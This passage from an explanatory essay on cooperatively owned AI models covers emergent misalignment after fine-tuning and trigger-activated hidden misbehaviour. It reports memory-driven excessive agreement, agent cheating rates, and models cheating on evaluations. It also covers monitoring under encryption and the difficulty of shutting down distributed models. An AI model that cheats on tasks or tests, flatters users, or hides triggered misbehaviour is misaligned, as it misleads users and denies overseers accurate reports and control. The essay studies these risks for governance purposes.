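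Fine-tuning can also spread bad behaviour beyond the subject of the training examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious or anti-human answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class, so the apparent intention seems to matter as well as the code.

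Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect later that year with bad medical advice, using only a rank-1 adapter. The damage is often reversible, since OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples largely restored a misaligned model. But a holder has to notice the problem first. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the bad behaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so ordinary tests would have missed it.

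A memory store can change a model's behaviour without any training. In a 2026 conference paper, Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested how several models responded when given that context. Summaries of the user, like those a memory feature keeps, produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including 45 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless memories can also make a harmful request look innocent. For example, a model might answer a question it should refuse because its memory store records that the user teaches chemistry. Testing the base model and adapter with an empty memory store would miss both problems.

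### How much depends on the base model

The choice of base model can matter more than anything the cooperative adds. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives results for several of the 20 models tested.

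| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 percent |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 percent |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 percent |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 percent |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 percent |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 percent |

The cheating rates of Google's three models range from 8 to almost 63 percent, so a cooperative can't choose a model by its developer's reputation. Cheating here means exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. A personal agent might mark a subscription as cancelled when it has only closed the reminder. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

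These figures are awkward for supporters of collective ownership. All the models in the table are closed, so a group can buy access to them but can't hold their weights. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, though Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse. Resistance to misuse also varies. In Gray Swan's public competition in November, people broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3 percent of attempts and those of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4 percent.

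Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reports that Anthropic found weak safeguards in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so a cooperative should check the finding independently. Strong capabilities combined with weak safeguards are still worrying, because a more capable model does more damage when something goes wrong.

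A group that wants to own its models may therefore have to accept worse behaviour, at least for agents. It could reduce the risk by using its own open-weight model for drafting letters and buying access to a better-behaved closed model for tasks that involve money or logins.

### Privacy and safety monitoring

Companies that can read their users' conversations can look for fraud, planned violence or an agent that has gone wrong. A cooperative may have promised not to read its members' conversations. The Inference Cooperative, for instance, offers encrypted enclaves so that nobody there can read members' prompts.

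Reading everything would be a bad use of the cooperative's time even without that promise. Suppose 10,000 members each have 300 conversations a month, and 30 of the three million conversations are dangerous. An automatic filter that catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would produce 27 real warnings and about 30,000 false ones. Somebody would have to read more than 1,100 private conversations for each dangerous one.

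The filter could instead run inside the enclave or on the member's device. It could refuse a request or show a warning, and send the cooperative only monthly totals. Members could check that the enclave was running the filter they had approved and nothing else. The cooperative might see, for example, that refusals had doubled, but it wouldn't know why unless some members chose to share their conversations. It also couldn't warn a possible victim.

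Limits on what agents can do are easier to reconcile with privacy. A cooperative can cap an agent's spending, require approval before it contacts a stranger, and log its payments and logins without recording what members say to it. These controls do little to prevent harmful advice, because the harm comes from the text itself.

### What a holder can do without reading conversations

A holder can test each combination of base model, adapter and memory before releasing it. If the true rate of harmful answers is 1 percent, 300 independent tests will produce no harmful answers only about 5 percent of the time, so that result gives reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. The same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests with no harmful answers. Automatic tests on this scale are feasible, but they only measure the kinds of request they contain.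 The model may also cheat on the tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

A register of adapters would help the holder act on test findings. It should record each adapter's base model and version, training sources, test results and known copies. If someone discovers a fault in a base model, the holder can use the register to find every affected member the same day.

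Holders can't expect to get all this information from the base model's developer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. About 75 percent had safety information in their documentation, but much of it was a general disclaimer that didn't explain how the model had been tested. Only 21 percent had an acceptable use policy. The more popular models were no better documented than the less popular ones.

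Chae and colleagues also doubt that many of the existing policies are enforceable, because users may never have agreed to them and the developer can't see what users do. A cooperative is better placed on the first point because its members sign an agreement when they join. It can hold them to a ban on impersonation or fraud, and expel a member who breaks it.

The cooperative will often learn about harm only if someone reports it. It should accept incident reports from members and outsiders, and the notice that identifies Marta's agent to Jonas is a good place to put the address for sending them. For the most serious cases, the cooperative could use the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes death, serious harm to health and serious harm to property.

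Small holders could also pay for audits together. If an audit of a popular base model and training method costs $50,000, 25 cooperatives of 2,000 members each could split it for $1 per member. The auditor should publish the findings, including bad ones, because the cooperatives all have an interest in a favourable report. The audit wouldn't cover each member's adapter, so the cooperatives would still have to run their own tests.

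### Stopping a model

The AI Act distinguishes withdrawing a system, which keeps it from reaching new users, from recalling it, which means getting it back from the people who already have it or disabling it for them. Any holder can stop supplying a model, but whether it can also recall the model depends on where the weights are.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the model | What could keep it going |
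|---|---|---|
| The holder runs it | The manager or the data centre | A backup that someone else can start |
| Members have copies | Each member, for their own copy | Any remaining copy |
| Many machines each hold a part | Everyone who holds a copy of the same part | A new participant who has copied that part |

#### When the holder runs the model

A holder that runs the models can switch one off for everyone within minutes, as OpenAI could reverse its flattering update to GPT-4o for all users. Because a members' vote would take days, the bylaws should let the manager suspend a model at once, but the suspension should lapse unless members or an independent panel confirm it within about a week. Without that limit, a manager could use a safety scare to remove a model just because it was expensive. Members should also be able to order a shutdown, which the second keyholder could carry out if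 the manager refused.

#### When members have copies

Once members have their own copies of a model, the cooperative needs their cooperation to withdraw it. If 95 percent of 10,000 members delete a faulty model when asked, 500 copies remain. If any member who kept a copy publishes it, nobody can recall the model.

The cooperative could keep more control by encrypting the model files and issuing a new key each month. A model would stop working when its key expired. But then a bad manager could disable the personal model of any member who complained, and a member who left would have a useless file.

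A copy of the model protects Carys if its holder behaves badly, but it also makes a dangerous model harder for a responsible holder to stop. For an adapter that helps one person write letters, her right to leave with a working model should usually come first, because the adapter can do only limited harm by itself. For an agent that can spend money or break into computers, the power to recall it matters more. A cooperative can handle these separately by letting members keep their adapters while it controls the agent's access to payments and accounts. If something goes wrong, it can cancel that access, and members can still use their adapters to write letters.

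#### When nobody has the whole model

Developers can also spread a model over machines that belong to many people. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines from 30 contributors, and could have stopped that training. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Alexander Long considers a network without such a coordinator, in which no participant can get the full weights. No one party could halt such a model, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem", but he argues that transparency and shared governance would still make these networks less risky than today's centralised development.

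Suppose a model has 20 parts, and ten participants each hold a copy of every part, making 200 participants in all. The model runs as long as at least one copy of each part is online. If each participant leaves with probability q, the chance that it keeps running is

(1 − q¹⁰)²⁰

A small group may be able to stop the model even when a majority cannot. If each participant is 50 percent likely to switch off in protest, the model still has a 98 percent chance of running. If each is 80 percent likely to switch off, that chance falls to about 10 percent. The ten people who hold the same part, however, could stop the model by themselves, provided nobody else had copied that part. The network could agree to obey a shutdown vote, but participants would have to run software that enforces the result, and some could remove it.

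Regulators would also have trouble stopping a collectively owned model, because they need someone to send an order to. When a consortium develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market, the European Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. If there is no coordinator, authorities could pursue individual participants, but the model might keep running after they left.

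### Duties to people outside the group

For outsiders, a cooperative is better than 10,000 people running models alone at home, because Jonas can complain to an organisation that has a register, insurance and the power to suspend an agent. A cooperative compares less well with a large AI company, which has more staff and money for safety and no duty to prefer its users over everyone else. The cooperative does have a duty to prefer its members, whose interests may conflict with other people's.

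The duty can be strict under English trust law. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), trustees appointed by the miners' union wanted a pension fund to avoid investing in industries that competed with coal. The High Court held that trustees must put the beneficiaries' interests first, which normally means their financial interests. A trustee of personal models could face a similar objection if it refused a profitable licence in order to protect strangers like Lena. The trustee must still obey the law, but many harmful uses are legal, so the trust deed should state that the trustee may refuse a use because of its effect on outsiders.

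Members may also share an interest in harming others. Suppose 2,000 landlords form a cooperative whose agents exchange information about rents. The cooperative could be democratic and loyal to its members and still raise rents for every tenant in the city, and more voting by members wouldn't help those tenants. In 2024 the US government sued RealPage, a software company, alleging that landlords used its product to share confidential data and keep rents high.

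Outsiders could have seats on the board. French law provides a suitable form, the *société coopérative d'intérêt collectif*, which must have at least three categories of members, including its workers and the users of its services. The cooperative can give each category a fixed share of the votes. But Jonas and Lena have little in common and belong to no organisation that could choose a representative, so a consumer group or tenants' union could nominate someone instead. One outsider on a board of nine can easily be outvoted, so a veto over a few matters, such as licences to profile people, would be more useful than a board seat.

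The founders can also use the constitution to limit what the model is used for, such as by banning the profiling of employees. These limits protect non-members only if somebody can enforce them, and members who profit from a breach are unlikely to sue. In England, a contract can give an outsider the right to enforce one of its terms, so the cooperative's user agreement could let anyone impersonated by a member's agent claim directly.

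Regulators can intervene without the cooperative's consent. National authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the AI Act, and the Commission can require the same of a base model's developer. July's amendments gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For a small cooperative, the threat of withdrawal matters far more than a fine. The maximum fine for small organisations that break the transparency rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so a cooperative with a turnover of €100,000 would pay at most €3,000.

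Anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, so Lena doesn't need to be a member or prove that the model contains her data. If her employer decides on promotions or dismissals using predictions about who will resign, the system is probably high-risk. From December 2, 2027, the employer will have to tell its workers that it uses the system and assign someone competent to oversee it.
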